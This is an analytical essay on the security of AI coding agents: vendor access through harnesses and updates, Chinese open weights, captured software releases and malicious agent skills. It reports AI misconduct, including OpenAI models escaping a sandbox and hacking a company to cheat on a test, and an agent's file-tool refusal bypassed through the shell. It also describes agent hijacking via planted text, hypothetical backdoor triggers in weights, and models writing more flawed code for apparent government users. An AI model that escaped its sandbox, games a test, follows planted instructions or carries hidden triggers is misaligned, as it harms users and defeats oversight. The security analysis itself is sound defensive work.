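Moonshot also offers a desktop version, which the memo does not cover. According to Kimi, this Mac and Windows program installs OpenClaw on the user's computer in one click and sets it up with a Kimi model. If the user already has another copy of OpenClaw, the program offers to import its memory, chat history and workspace files.

IAPS is mainly worried about where the data goes. Moonshot's privacy policy names a Singapore company as the provider and never mentions China. IAPS doubts that having a Singapore provider protects anyone, because Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law gives the authorities broad powers to compel Chinese companies and their subsidiaries to provide access to data. The policy also allows Moonshot to collect prompts, files and outputs, share them with affiliates for undefined "internal administration", and keep them for as long as its legal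 obligations require.

The memo compares always-on agents with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. TikTok learns what people watch and like in a single app, whereas an always-on agent could see most of what they do on their devices, so IAPS thinks the risks could exceed TikTok's if enough people adopted such agents. The comparison is also political. Kimi's model cost about an eighth as much as leading American ones when IAPS wrote, and people who build their routines around a cheap service will resist losing it, which will make it harder for the government to act later.

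TikTok is a good comparison for surveillance but a poor one for control, since a video app does not normally run commands on its user's laptop. Kaspersky's antivirus software would have been a closer comparison. IAPS does describe shell access as a danger to companies whose staff use these agents, but its memo never mentions Kaspersky, antivirus software or updates.

It is really a memo about hosted agents. Moonshot never gave up its access to a model on its own servers, so Kimi Claw has nothing to restore. Moonshot had also published the weights of the model that the memo discusses, Kimi K2.5, and someone who ran those weights with another company's harness would have had no connection to Moonshot at all. The memo does support the premises about states, and the plugin shows that a Chinese developer of open weights also puts its own software on users' machines. (IAPS wants the US government's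 security assessment to give particular weight to "Bring Your Own Claw", which seems right.)

Several of the dangers in the memo don't depend on Moonshot either. Hundreds of malicious skills appeared on OpenClaw's marketplace within weeks of its launch, and one flaw let attackers take over a local copy through a single link. An American company hosting the same agent would have faced both problems.

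### How far the antivirus comparison holds

The analogy is weakest on privileges, because a coding agent normally has one user's rights, whereas Kaspersky's products had kernel access. SecureWorld's *Your AI Coding Assistant Has Root Access* says coding tools have "system-level privileges", but this is true only if the user runs them as an administrator.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, use a similar phrase more carefully. Ring 0 is the processor's most privileged level, where the kernel runs, and they apply the name to agents as a metaphor for the user's full authority. They looked in coding agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent, and 65 were missing, most of which were protections. In one experiment, the agent's file tool refused to write a file, but the same write then succeeded through the shell. The agent therefore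 has few internal limits on what it does with the user's account, but nothing in these findings gives it more authority than that account has.

Because of this difference, security software can still monitor the agent. A malicious antivirus program would be much harder to catch, since it is often the program that does the monitoring. Sophos, a security company, reported in July 2026 that coding agents were setting off its detection rules. In one case, OpenAI's Codex tried several ways to download and run a Python installer, which is also how human intruders behave. But Sophos had already adjusted one of its rules to raise fewer false alarms about agents, and changes like that could let some harmful commands through.

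Antivirus software also reaches more machines than a coding tool, which is mostly on the computers of people who write code. A company typically installs antivirus software on nearly every computer it owns, including servers, so one bad update can hit all of them at once.

The reply is that those people's rights extend well beyond their own computers. Shrivu Shankar of the security company Abnormal AI points out that engineers typically have access to production systems, which serve customers, and that their agents inherit that access. Suppose a vendor sends a malicious update to one programmer. The new version reads an access key from the programmer's home folder and uses it to add a few lines to the employer's code, or to publish a new version of a package that thousands of other projects use. The employer's systems then build the altered program and deliver it to customers, on whose systems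 it may run with far higher privileges than the coding tool had.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) notes that a sandbox can protect the programmer's computer and still leave an agent able to misuse remote services through legitimate credentials. The agent's requests carry a valid key, so the remote service has no basis for refusing them. According to an analysis quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), an attack on the coding agent Cline caused it to pass the authority developers had given it to a separate agent they had never chosen.

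This route has more steps than an antivirus update. An employer can block many of those steps by requiring a second person to approve each change, issuing keys that expire within hours, or keeping the keys for publishing software off programmers' machines. A lone maintainer of a popular free package may have none of these safeguards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also saw that Kaspersky's worldwide scanning gave it early, non-public knowledge of flaws in other companies' software. A coding tool could give its vendor a similar advantage, because it reads customers' unpublished source code. If the tool sent that code to the vendor, the vendor could find flaws in it and learn how to attack the finished product without planting anything in it.

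So the privileges are not comparable, but the possible harm sometimes is. The premise about access holds up well for a programmer who can publish widely used software. It is much weaker for a student with a hobby project, whose files and passwords are still exposed but whose account gives no access to other people's systems.

### What a vendor could do and what it has done

All four premises concern what a vendor could do, so they can all be true of a vendor that has never harmed a customer. Governments accepted this kind of reasoning about Kaspersky. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2022) noted that the BSI advised against Kaspersky's products because the software has far-reaching rights, without proof that it posed a concrete threat.

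The earlier American case also included a claim about particular people. When the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky's products in 2017, its official Manfra told Congress that the department was concerned about Russian law, the software's privileges, and ties between certain Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence. Kaspersky (2017) replied that it had no inappropriate ties with any government. That reply addresses the claim about people but does little against the four premises, because an honest company can also receive an order.

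If a vendor's good behaviour cannot weaken the argument, the argument also can't be used to judge how likely the harm is. Most self-updating programs, including photo editors and games, could steal their users' files, and some of their makers are in rival states. A buyer needs some idea of the odds to decide which programs to avoid, and the IAPS memo on Kimi Claw offers little help. It cites no case in which Moonshot gave a user's data to the Chinese authorities or turned an agent against its user. There is evidence about the conduct of some vendors. Abdullahi (2026), in *Z.ai Disables ZCode Features Over Privacy Concerns*, reported that Z.ai switched off parts of its coding tool after reports that it had tried to upload users' repositories. But even a confirmed upload would not show that a government had asked for it.

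The vendor's ability to misuse the software may alone be enough reason for a defence contractor to refuse it, because the contractor might discover misuse only after losing something it can't get back. Most individual users have less reason to worry about a foreign state. The BSI made a similar distinction about Kaspersky. It said consumers were possibly the least likely targets, while operators of critical infrastructure and organisations with special security interests were particularly at risk.

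## The view that models and tools can be kept apart

A buyer who distrusts a developer can refuse its software and still use its weights. People who recommend this can accept nearly everything in the previous argument, including that a self-updating harness gives its vendor a way into the user's machine. They point out that the weights and the harness are separate products, and that the user chooses each one. Someone who runs Moonshot's weights in Claude Code has given that access to Anthropic and none to Moonshot. Someone who runs the same weights in an open-source harness, and upgrades it only after reading what changed, has given very little access to anyone. On this view, a buyer should ask who maintains the harness, since they can't learn that from where the weights came from.

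The view depends on the weights having no connection of their own, and on two other conditions. The model must work well enough in a harness its developer didn't make, because otherwise switching to one isn't a practical option. The developer must also have no other practical way to steer a frozen copy, such as through the text the model reads while it works.

Sharma, who teaches law at Fordham University, agrees about the weight file itself. She writes that "vendors surrender their leashes once the weights ship" and says a downloaded file is unlike a Huawei network switch.

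*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how Hugging Face relied on this separation in July 2026. OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test had escaped their sandbox and hacked the company in order to cheat. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intrusion with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it meant sending them real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, on its own hardware, so it did not have to send the data to anyone. Agents using the model went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours. Taking only the weights also let Hugging Face avoid Z.ai's coding tool, which had reportedly tried to upload users' repositories.

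### Chinese weights inside American companies

The November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party looked at three American companies that use Chinese model weights. Two of them, Airbnb and DoorDash, told the committees that they had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had paid them nothing, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

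Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. This arrangement gives Alibaba no way to read the conversations, change the models or switch them off. The committees want Chinese models out of federal contract work, but IANS reports that even they think user data is much less likely to go directly to China when the models run on American servers.

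DoorDash was using 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It had built one model into a larger system and estimated that replacing it could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Six months is a significant delay, but it comes from DoorDash's own engineering, and the old model would keep working in the meantime. Kaspersky's American customers were worse off, because their antivirus software began losing value as soon as the updates stopped.

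The same independence makes the models hard to track. Downloading a model requires no contract or payment, so neither its developer nor the US government can easily tell where it ends up. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which summarises part of the House report.

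A support assistant probably has much less access than an agent that runs commands on a programmer's computer. The committees' third company, Anysphere, is a closer test because it makes the coding tool Cursor. In March 2026 it launched a model for Cursor called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* points out that the launch post did not name the underlying model. An outside developer found an identifier in Cursor's responses that referred to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Anysphere confirmed that Composer 2 was built on it. Moonshot said that Cursor had permission through a commercial partnership facilitated by Fireworks AI, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. Unlike Airbnb and DoorDash, Anysphere therefore had an arrangement that involved the model's developer.

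That arrangement gave Moonshot no access to Cursor's users. Anysphere trained the final model, sells use of it by the token (a fragment of text) and maintains the tool. A customer concerned about access therefore has reason to be concerned about Anysphere, which holds whatever powers the tool and the hosted model provide. Those powers can also pass to a new owner without users installing anything, as happened when SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, which Constantin (2026) noted in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*.

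Anysphere told the committees that it "plans to explore phasing out" Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk, but gave no timetable. Cursor has also announced that it is training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. Moonshot has no ongoing access to cut off, so that can't be the reason. But customers or the government might object to the Chinese base, and the base could have flaws that survive further training. A Cursor vice president said that only about a quarter of the computing power spent on the final model went into the Kimi base, but that share is a poor measure of how much of Kimi's behaviour remains.

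### Dependence without access

Most of Sharma's essay is about how a country can own a copy of the weights and still come to depend on the supplier, both for the next release and through the chips, cloud services and licence terms that surround the model. In 2025 Malaysia launched what it called sovereign AI, which was DeepSeek running on Huawei chips, and withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Alibaba gives Qwen away partly to bring customers to Alibaba Cloud. The licence for Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement. DeepSeek released a model in 2025 that used a data format designed, the company said, for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had a later DeepSeek model running on the day it came out.

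Her account of Huawei is similar. The US government feared that China would use Huawei's equipment to spy on networks or shut them down, yet nobody has publicly confirmed a case of state espionage through a Huawei backdoor. China gained leverage because customers could no longer do without the equipment. In 2006 ZTE, another Chinese supplier, offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to recover some bargaining power. The US Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural networks. The approved costs later reached $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished after six years.

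The chairmen of the two House committees also compare Chinese models to Huawei's equipment and fear another expensive removal. Sharma thinks the comparison fails for the weights but holds for the rest of the stack. Nobody can embargo a file that people have already copied, or remove it like a radio, and moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days. DoorDash's estimates support her on this point, at least for models that a company hasn't built deeply into its systems. She considers the present dependence shallow because a ministry could still retrain on an American model next quarter.

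This kind of dependence gives the supplier only one of the three powers a vendor can have, the power to withdraw something, and mostly that means things the customer doesn't have yet. This could be valuable to a government in a trade dispute, but it doesn't let anyone read files or run commands on the customer's computers.

Some layers of the stack give the developer more access than the weights do. A government that runs Qwen on Alibaba Cloud, for example, has put its data back on Alibaba's machines. Agent software is another such layer. Sharma mentions that Zhipu (Z.ai) offers "sovereign AI agents" to governments in China's Belt and Road programme, but she doesn't discuss who updates the software. A ministry that took the agent along with the weights could end up depending on a supplier that can also change the software on the ministry's machines. A buyer can keep the model and the agent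 separate, but the supplier has good commercial reasons to bundle them, and a bundle is usually less work to install.

### Does a model need its maker's harness?

Developers train some models inside the harness that customers will use, so those models might well do worse in other harnesses. Cursor trained Composer 2 in realistic sessions with the same tools as the finished product, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a close match between training and use as its main lesson. If such training made a model useless in any other harness, a developer could publish the weights and users would still need its software.

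*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) reports large losses of this kind. The study tested open models of 30 to 32 billion parameters on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems from GitHub. Other teams had fine-tuned these models as coding agents, in some cases using only recordings from one harness, OpenHands. One model solved 49.7% of the problems in OpenHands but only 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines. Another fell from 52.6% to 8.4% in OpenCode, largely because OpenCode couldn't parse the format the model used to request tools.

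They blame the fine-tuning, since the original models' scores varied by fewer percentage points from one harness to another. The pattern is less clear when the changes are measured proportionally. Qwen3-32B, one of the original models, dropped from 29.0% in OpenHands to 8.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Small models may simply struggle with a harness that gives them little help.

Newer models straight from their developers cope much better with a change of harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven of them in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the same benchmark. Because an agent can succeed at a task one day and fail it the next, they also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result on a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating the run unchanged. Changing the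 model altered 26%. On the larger set of remaining tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

Other 2026 studies compared a model's home harness with outside ones on different kinds of work. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 36 long research and engineering tasks, with three attempts at each. *RefCraft* (2026) tested agents on building websites from visual references, and *EverydayBench* (2026) tested them on everyday digital work such as looking things up, comparing options and making plans.

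| Model and test | Maker's own harness | Other harnesses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, tasks passed out of 45 (Liu and Han) | 21 | Claude Code 21 and 23 (two runs), mini-SWE-agent 22, OpenCode 19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, tasks passed out of 45 (Liu and Han) | 36, 37 and 36 (three runs) | mini-SWE-agent 37, OpenCode 38 |
| Kimi K2.7-Code, average score from 0 to 1, compared with Claude Code (Li and colleagues) | 0.055 higher | OpenCode 0.046 higher |
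| GPT-6 Astra, overall score on 32 tasks (*RefCraft*) | 53.0 | Claude Code 51.3, OpenCode 49.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, share of 77 tasks passed (*EverydayBench*) | 32.5% | Goose 22.1%, Pi 20.8%, Qwen Code 13.0% |

DeepSeek and Moonshot both publish weights, so their results matter most here. DeepSeek's model gained nothing from DeepSeek's own harness. Moonshot's model scored higher in Moonshot's harness than in Claude Code, but it recovered most of that difference in OpenCode, which is open source and works with any company's models. Switching from Moonshot's harness to OpenCode would have lowered the score by about 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhipu advertises that its model scores 2.4 points higher in its own harness than in Claude Code. That gain is also small, given that ten identical runs on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points in earlier research cited by Liu and Han.

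GPT-5.6 Luna, a hosted model, is the only one that does much better in its own developer's harness, Codex. Codex may suit Luna in particular, or it may be better at that sort of work than the other three harnesses. With a stronger model, GPT-6 Sol, the gap between Codex and Qwen Code was smaller (39.0% against 32.5%), even though Codex ran at a higher effort setting. Codex isn't better for every model. In *RefCraft*'s tests, Kimi K3 scored lower in Codex (43.1) than in OpenCode (48.2) or Claude Code (49.4).

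Some combinations of model and harness fail badly. Salapa (2026), in *kw-bench*, gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash two hours to reconstruct five years of a fictional company's sales-tax records. It scored 0.542 out of 1 in OpenCode and 0.528 in micro-cc, both independent harnesses, but zero in Claude Code and Codex. Salapa attributes this partly to tools and default settings designed for the harness maker's own model. This was a single task, and in Liu and Han's tests the same model fixed software bugs about as well in Claude Code as in other harnesses. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) found that GLM-4.6, a Zhipu model, scored 0.78 in OpenCode and 0.44 in Aider, a code-editing tool that the researchers used to write answers to engineering questions. Neither harness comes from Zhipu, so the lower score came from choosing the wrong independent tool.

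*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) also found substantial differences between seven harnesses, with models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But Hermes Agent had the highest average with each of the three models. At most one of the three companies could have made it, so at least two of the models did best in another developer's software.

Cost varies more between harnesses than success rate does. With Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, Liu and Han paid 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks the model solved. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost per attempt hardly differed between harnesses.

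Recent models, then, usually lose little or no performance outside the developer's harness. Buyers still have to test each combination of model and harness, because a result from one model doesn't carry over to the next. A developer could also train a future model so narrowly that it works properly only with the developer's own tools. That would be a reason to refuse that model, but it wouldn't affect copies of existing models.

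### Steering a frozen model through text

Even a harness from a trusted company gives the model text written by strangers. An attacker can put malicious instructions in an email, a website or a code repository, and an agent that reads them may follow them, for example by sending out its user's data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that evaluates AI models, calls this agent hijacking. The attacker doesn't need to change the weights or use an update channel.

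CAISI's tests suggest that some models resist hijacking much better than others. In its mid-2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI found that the model "appears potentially more robust" against hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That comparison doesn't establish how GLM-5.2 would do against American models. An earlier CAISI evaluation had found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. Before that, CAISI had used AgentDojo, a testing framework from ETH Zurich, to experiment with the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it chose because the model was among the best at resisting such attacks. The agent was given a user's task and tools to complete it in simulated settings, such as an office workspace and a bank.

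So the choice of weights affects security even when the developer has no access to the machine. A buyer who pairs a trustworthy harness with an easily manipulated model is exposed to anyone who can write text that the agent will read.

Planted text is still a much weaker form of control than a software update. An update runs as written on every computer that installs it, while planted text works only if an agent happens to read it, the model follows it over the user's request, and the harness allows the resulting action. The harness's maintainer can also add defences at that last step. Frozen weights do help the attacker, because anyone can download an identical copy to practise on and the developer can't repair the copies already in use. A weakness therefore lasts until the user changes the model or the harness compensates for it.

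Planted text is also harder to keep secret. It usually has to sit where other people and agents can find it, even if a casual reader would overlook it. It also becomes part of the model's input, so a harness that logs its sessions keeps a copy. By contrast, a vendor's update can change what the program records, and a remote setting can apply to a single user without changing the program's checksum.

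The two methods differ most in who can use them. Only the vendor, or someone who has broken into its systems, can send an update. Criminals, rival companies and any government can plant text, and the developer of the weights has no special advantage in doing so. Hijacking is therefore a serious danger to users, but it doesn't give the developer in particular a way to regain access.

A hidden trigger would be an exception. If a developer had trained a model to behave differently when it read a phrase nobody else knew, the developer could influence frozen copies long after release, whichever harness they ran in. The developer would still have to get the phrase to the model, and the harness could still block the model's resulting actions. But the method would be more reliable than ordinary hijacking, and only the developer could use it. The research on poisoned documents that Fedasiuk cites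 suggests that such triggers are feasible, and a tester looking for one would have to guess the phrase.

### Flaws that come with the weights

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested whether Chinese models write worse code for some users than for others. Its report, *What's in America's Code?*, covers four Chinese models (Qwen3-Coder, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro) and one American model, Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers gave each model the same programming tasks but varied the part of its instructions that described who it was working for, from a US federal agency to a local football fan club. They repeated key tests up to 15 times, because the same request can produce safe code once and faulty code the next time.

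None of the models generated a backdoor, but three of the four Chinese models wrote code with more exploitable flaws when the user appeared to work for the US government. In one test, the models built an administration console, first for an unspecified user and then for a government agency. The number of vulnerabilities rose by about 130% for Qwen3-Coder and by 20% or less for MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Kimi K2.5 showed no change, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote somewhat safer code for the agency. Standard security scanners missed many of the flaws.

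The result for Qwen3-Coder is large enough to take seriously, but the evidence has several weaknesses. The researchers could score only 1,016 of 3,389 test runs for vulnerabilities, because the models refused so many requests. The published findings cover only English prompts. Booz Allen says the Chinese models refused every request on a subject sensitive to Beijing while accepting the same request about Russia, but this is hard to reconcile with its own figures, which show DeepSeek V4-Pro refusing only 8% of the China-related tasks on average. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* adds that Booz Allen sells AI evaluation services, and that the firm says its evidence doesn't show deliberate insertion. Training data shaped by Chinese censorship could have produced the same pattern without anyone intending it.

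Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, which had the lowest overall vulnerability score of the five. On that measure, Anysphere's choice of base model looks fairly good, though Booz Allen tested the original rather than Cursor's retrained version.

Even a deliberate flaw of this kind would be a poor substitute for an update channel, because the developer couldn't aim it at a new target after release and would have no connection for finding out where the faulty code ended up. Users can defend themselves by having people or a different model review the code, whichever harness produced it. The effect also depended on the information about the user in the model's instructions. In a coding agent, the harness supplies many of those instructions, so the company that maintains it has considerable influence over whether the model is told that it is working for a government.

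## The view that every update channel is a risk, whoever owns it

A third view holds that the danger lies in the update channel itself and that the vendor's nationality is secondary. Anyone who can publish the next release has the vendor's access to every machine that installs it. That person could be a thief using a programmer's stolen credentials. This view therefore questions an assumption shared by buyers who avoid foreign vendors and buyers who pick a harness from a company they trust, which is that the company controls what its update channel delivers.

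The BSI's warning about Kaspersky covered hackers as well as governments. The risk from hackers weakens the case for getting models and agent software from different companies. A user who runs Moonshot's weights in an American company's harness has kept Moonshot out, but anyone who breaks into the American company may still get in through its updates.

Unlike the argument about compelled vendors, this one is supported by actual cases. Outsiders have taken control of releases of programming tools at least four times since July 2025.

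### Four captured releases

In July 2025 an intruder got malicious code into Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant for the editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used an overly permissive credential in the extension's build system to add the code to the public repository. Amazon's release process then automatically included it in version 1.84.0. A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' machines. Amazon withdrew the version and released 1.85.0.

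The intruder's mistake protected Amazon's customers, since the code had already passed through Amazon's own process. Outside researchers had to report the problem. AWS at first described the change as "attempted" and said it had affected no end users. Two days later it acknowledged distributing the code. It has not said how many people received version 1.84.0, how long that version was available or how many copies arrived by automatic update.

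Cline is an open-source coding agent. On February 17, 2026, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), someone used a stolen publishing credential to release version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool on npm. The only addition was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. A monitoring system at the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later, but it stayed available for about eight hours. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, put the number of downloads at roughly 4,000.

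Cline calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. Likhith disagrees and makes the stronger case. OpenClaw runs permanently in the background, can execute commands and read access keys, and stays on the machine after the user removes Cline. Neither account reports that anyone lost data.

The release reached people and build systems that ran the install command during those eight hours without specifying a version. Neither account describes installed copies updating themselves. Cline's editor extensions, one of which has 11 million users by Cline's count, were unaffected, but the weakness that exposed the npm credential had also put their publishing credentials at risk. The researcher Adnan Khan had reported the weakness on January 1, and Cline acted only when he made it public on February 9. Cline then replaced the extensions' credentials but deleted the wrong npm credential,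 so the exposed one kept working.

The most damaging case involved Nx Console, an editor extension for a set of build tools called Nx. The extension isn't an agent, but it runs in the same editors as coding agents and with the same user's permissions. This was the second attack on Nx in less than a year, after one in August 2025 that targeted the project's npm packages directly, according to *NX compromised*.

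Hsu's *Postmortem* traces the 2026 attack to another project. On May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. An Nx contributor's computer installed one of them 77 minutes after its release, and the package stole the contributor's GitHub credential. Nx had set a seven-day wait for new packages, but its outdated package manager ignored the setting. On May 18, an attacker used the contributor's identity to publish Nx Console 18.95.0 in two extension marketplaces. A maintainer noticed a routine email about the unplanned release and withdrew the release from Microsoft's marketplace 17 minutes after the upload. The release stayed up for 36 minutes on the other marketplace, Open VSX, which sends no such emails.

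Microsoft counted 28 installations and Open VSX 41 downloads, but Nx's own usage data showed that the malicious version started about 6,000 times. One machine can start it more than once, but 69 new installations would have had to average about 87 starts each. Hsu suggests that Microsoft's figure may leave out updates. If so, automatic updates probably installed most of the copies. Hsu told anyone who had automatic updating switched on during those minutes to assume that their machine was compromised.

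The extension collected passwords and access keys and left a backdoor. One recipient worked at GitHub. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says only that a third party's "poisoned" extension compromised an employee's device, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security incident impacting GitHub internal repositories* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console 18.95.0. The attacker copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. GitHub found no evidence of harm to customers' repositories. As a precaution, it replaced the key used to sign updates for GitHub Enterprise Server, which customers run on their own machines.

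A compromised package led to a compromised extension, which gave the attacker access to GitHub, a company that signs updates for other organisations. GitHub has not said that the attacker obtained the signing key, but it considered the risk serious enough to make every customer of that product install a new one. AI model vendors are exposed to the same kind of attack chain. ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026) lists OpenAI and Mistral AI among the other companies affected, but does not make clear whether the extension or the earlier TanStack attack was responsible.

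Cursor's *Security notice* reported that on October 29, 2026, Cursor's extension marketplace carried a malicious version of Claude Code's editor extension that Anthropic did not make, and that at most 5,000 users were affected. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) adds that the tampered copies, numbered 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, were available for about 11 hours on Windows and macOS. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they collected information about the computer and tried to open a connection through which an outsider could control it.

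An Anthropic employee said that the copies on Anthropic's own channels were fine. That was little help to people who got the extension from Cursor, because they relied on both companies and only one had kept its channel secure. Cursor's warning covered both new installations and updates but didn't include how many happened automatically. At the time, Claude Code's terminal program could still install or update editor extensions by itself, so if it used Cursor's marketplace, some people may have received the malicious version without choosing to install anything.

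### Automatic updates, nationality and valid signatures

Automatic updating seems to have been decisive for Nx Console and irrelevant for Cline's tool. For the other two, the published figures don't show whether it mattered. In all four cases, people received the newest version soon after it appeared, whether their software fetched it or they installed it themselves. A user who turns off automatic updates but always installs the latest release by hand is therefore about as exposed as before, at least on the days when they install something.

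None of these vendors is Chinese or Russian, so a ban based on nationality, like the one on Kaspersky, would not have prevented any of the four attacks.

A foreign government can also be the thief. *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon linked a surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group. North Korea has no popular coding tool through which to reach foreign programmers, but it doesn't need one if it can take over somebody else's.

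Signatures offer less protection than they seem to, because an attacker who controls a project's build system can produce validly signed packages. StepSecurity spotted the false Cline release partly because it lacked provenance, a signed record that connects a package to its source code and the system that built it. The malicious TanStack packages had valid provenance because the attackers published them through TanStack's own build system. Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) records the same thing happening in August 2026 with ten malicious versions of a code generator.

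The publishing system itself can also have flaws. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in how npm confirms that a release comes from the right build system. The affected packages had about 10 million downloads in total.

### How many skills are malicious

An attacker can publish a skill and wait for people to install it, which is easier than capturing someone else's channel. Researchers have measured this tactic more thoroughly than the capture of releases, because public registries let them download nearly every skill. The share of skills they flagged ranges from less than one percent to more than a quarter.

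Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the most careful count of malicious skills in *Do Not Mention This to the User*. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries and searched the text and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as reading access keys or sending data to outside servers. They ran each of the 4,287 resulting candidates in an isolated environment with fake credentials and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 showed warning signs. Two researchers examined those independently and confirmed 157 as malicious, and the registries removed all 157.

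*MalSkills* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covered more registries but did not run the skills. Its software traced how sensitive operations in different files fit together, such as one file naming a password store and another sending out the store's contents. It flagged 620 skills, and reviewers confirmed 400 of them.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, counted a skill as "vulnerable" if their scanner, which combined fixed rules with language-model analysis, found at least one of 14 patterns in it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, reports a count by the firm Koi Security for ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, in early 2026.

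| Study | Skills examined | What counted | Number found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | Malicious behaviour in a test run, confirmed by two reviewers | 157 | 0.16% |
| Wang and colleagues | 150,108 | Flagged by software, confirmed malicious by hand | 400 | 0.27% |
| Koi Security, reported by Bhardwaj | 2,857 | Identified as malicious | 341 | 11.9% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one risky pattern | 8,126 | 26.1% |

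Most of the gap between 0.16% and 26.1% comes from what each figure counts. The larger one includes deliberate theft, careless programming and features that are merely risky. A skill that doesn't specify exact versions of the packages it uses counts as vulnerable, even if its author is honest. So does a security tool that has to scan for passwords to do its job, and 67.4% of the security skills in a smaller sample were "vulnerable" in this sense. Only 5.2% of all the skills had patterns in their files that the study classed as strong signs of malice, and nobody had seen those skills do any harm.

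False alarms matter too, because malicious skills are rare. *MalSkillBench* (2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. The best scanner overall found 98.4% of the malicious skills but also flagged 937 of the harmless ones, or 23.4%. If it checked a registry of 100,000 skills, of which 160 were malicious, it would flag about 157 of the malicious skills and some 23,400 harmless ones, so only about one flagged skill in 150 would be malicious.

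The low figure may leave out skills that delay their attacks. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran each candidate for only 60 seconds. They later reviewed a sample of 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks the test had missed. Across all the unconfirmed candidates, that would add about 80 malicious skills. But 93.2% of the sample contained dormant triggers that had not gone off within the minute, and the researchers did not classify these as harmful or harmless. If all of these were malicious, the overall rate would be roughly 4%. The researchers rightly call their count of 157 a lower bound.

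ClawHub's much higher rate comes from a single campaign, which accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi first found. By mid-February 2026 Koi had found 824, but the marketplace had grown past 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a Cisco estimate that the same campaign planted more than 800 skills, "roughly 20% of the registry". Those two percentages can't both describe the marketplace at the same size. *Technical Report* (2026) reports 76 malicious ClawHub skills confirmed by hand, but the team had no time to check everything its software flagged.

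A few attackers account for most of the other totals as well. One attacker was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed, and two accounts published 81% of the 703 real-world examples in *MalSkillBench*. These rates can therefore change a lot when one person uploads a batch of skills or a registry closes one account.

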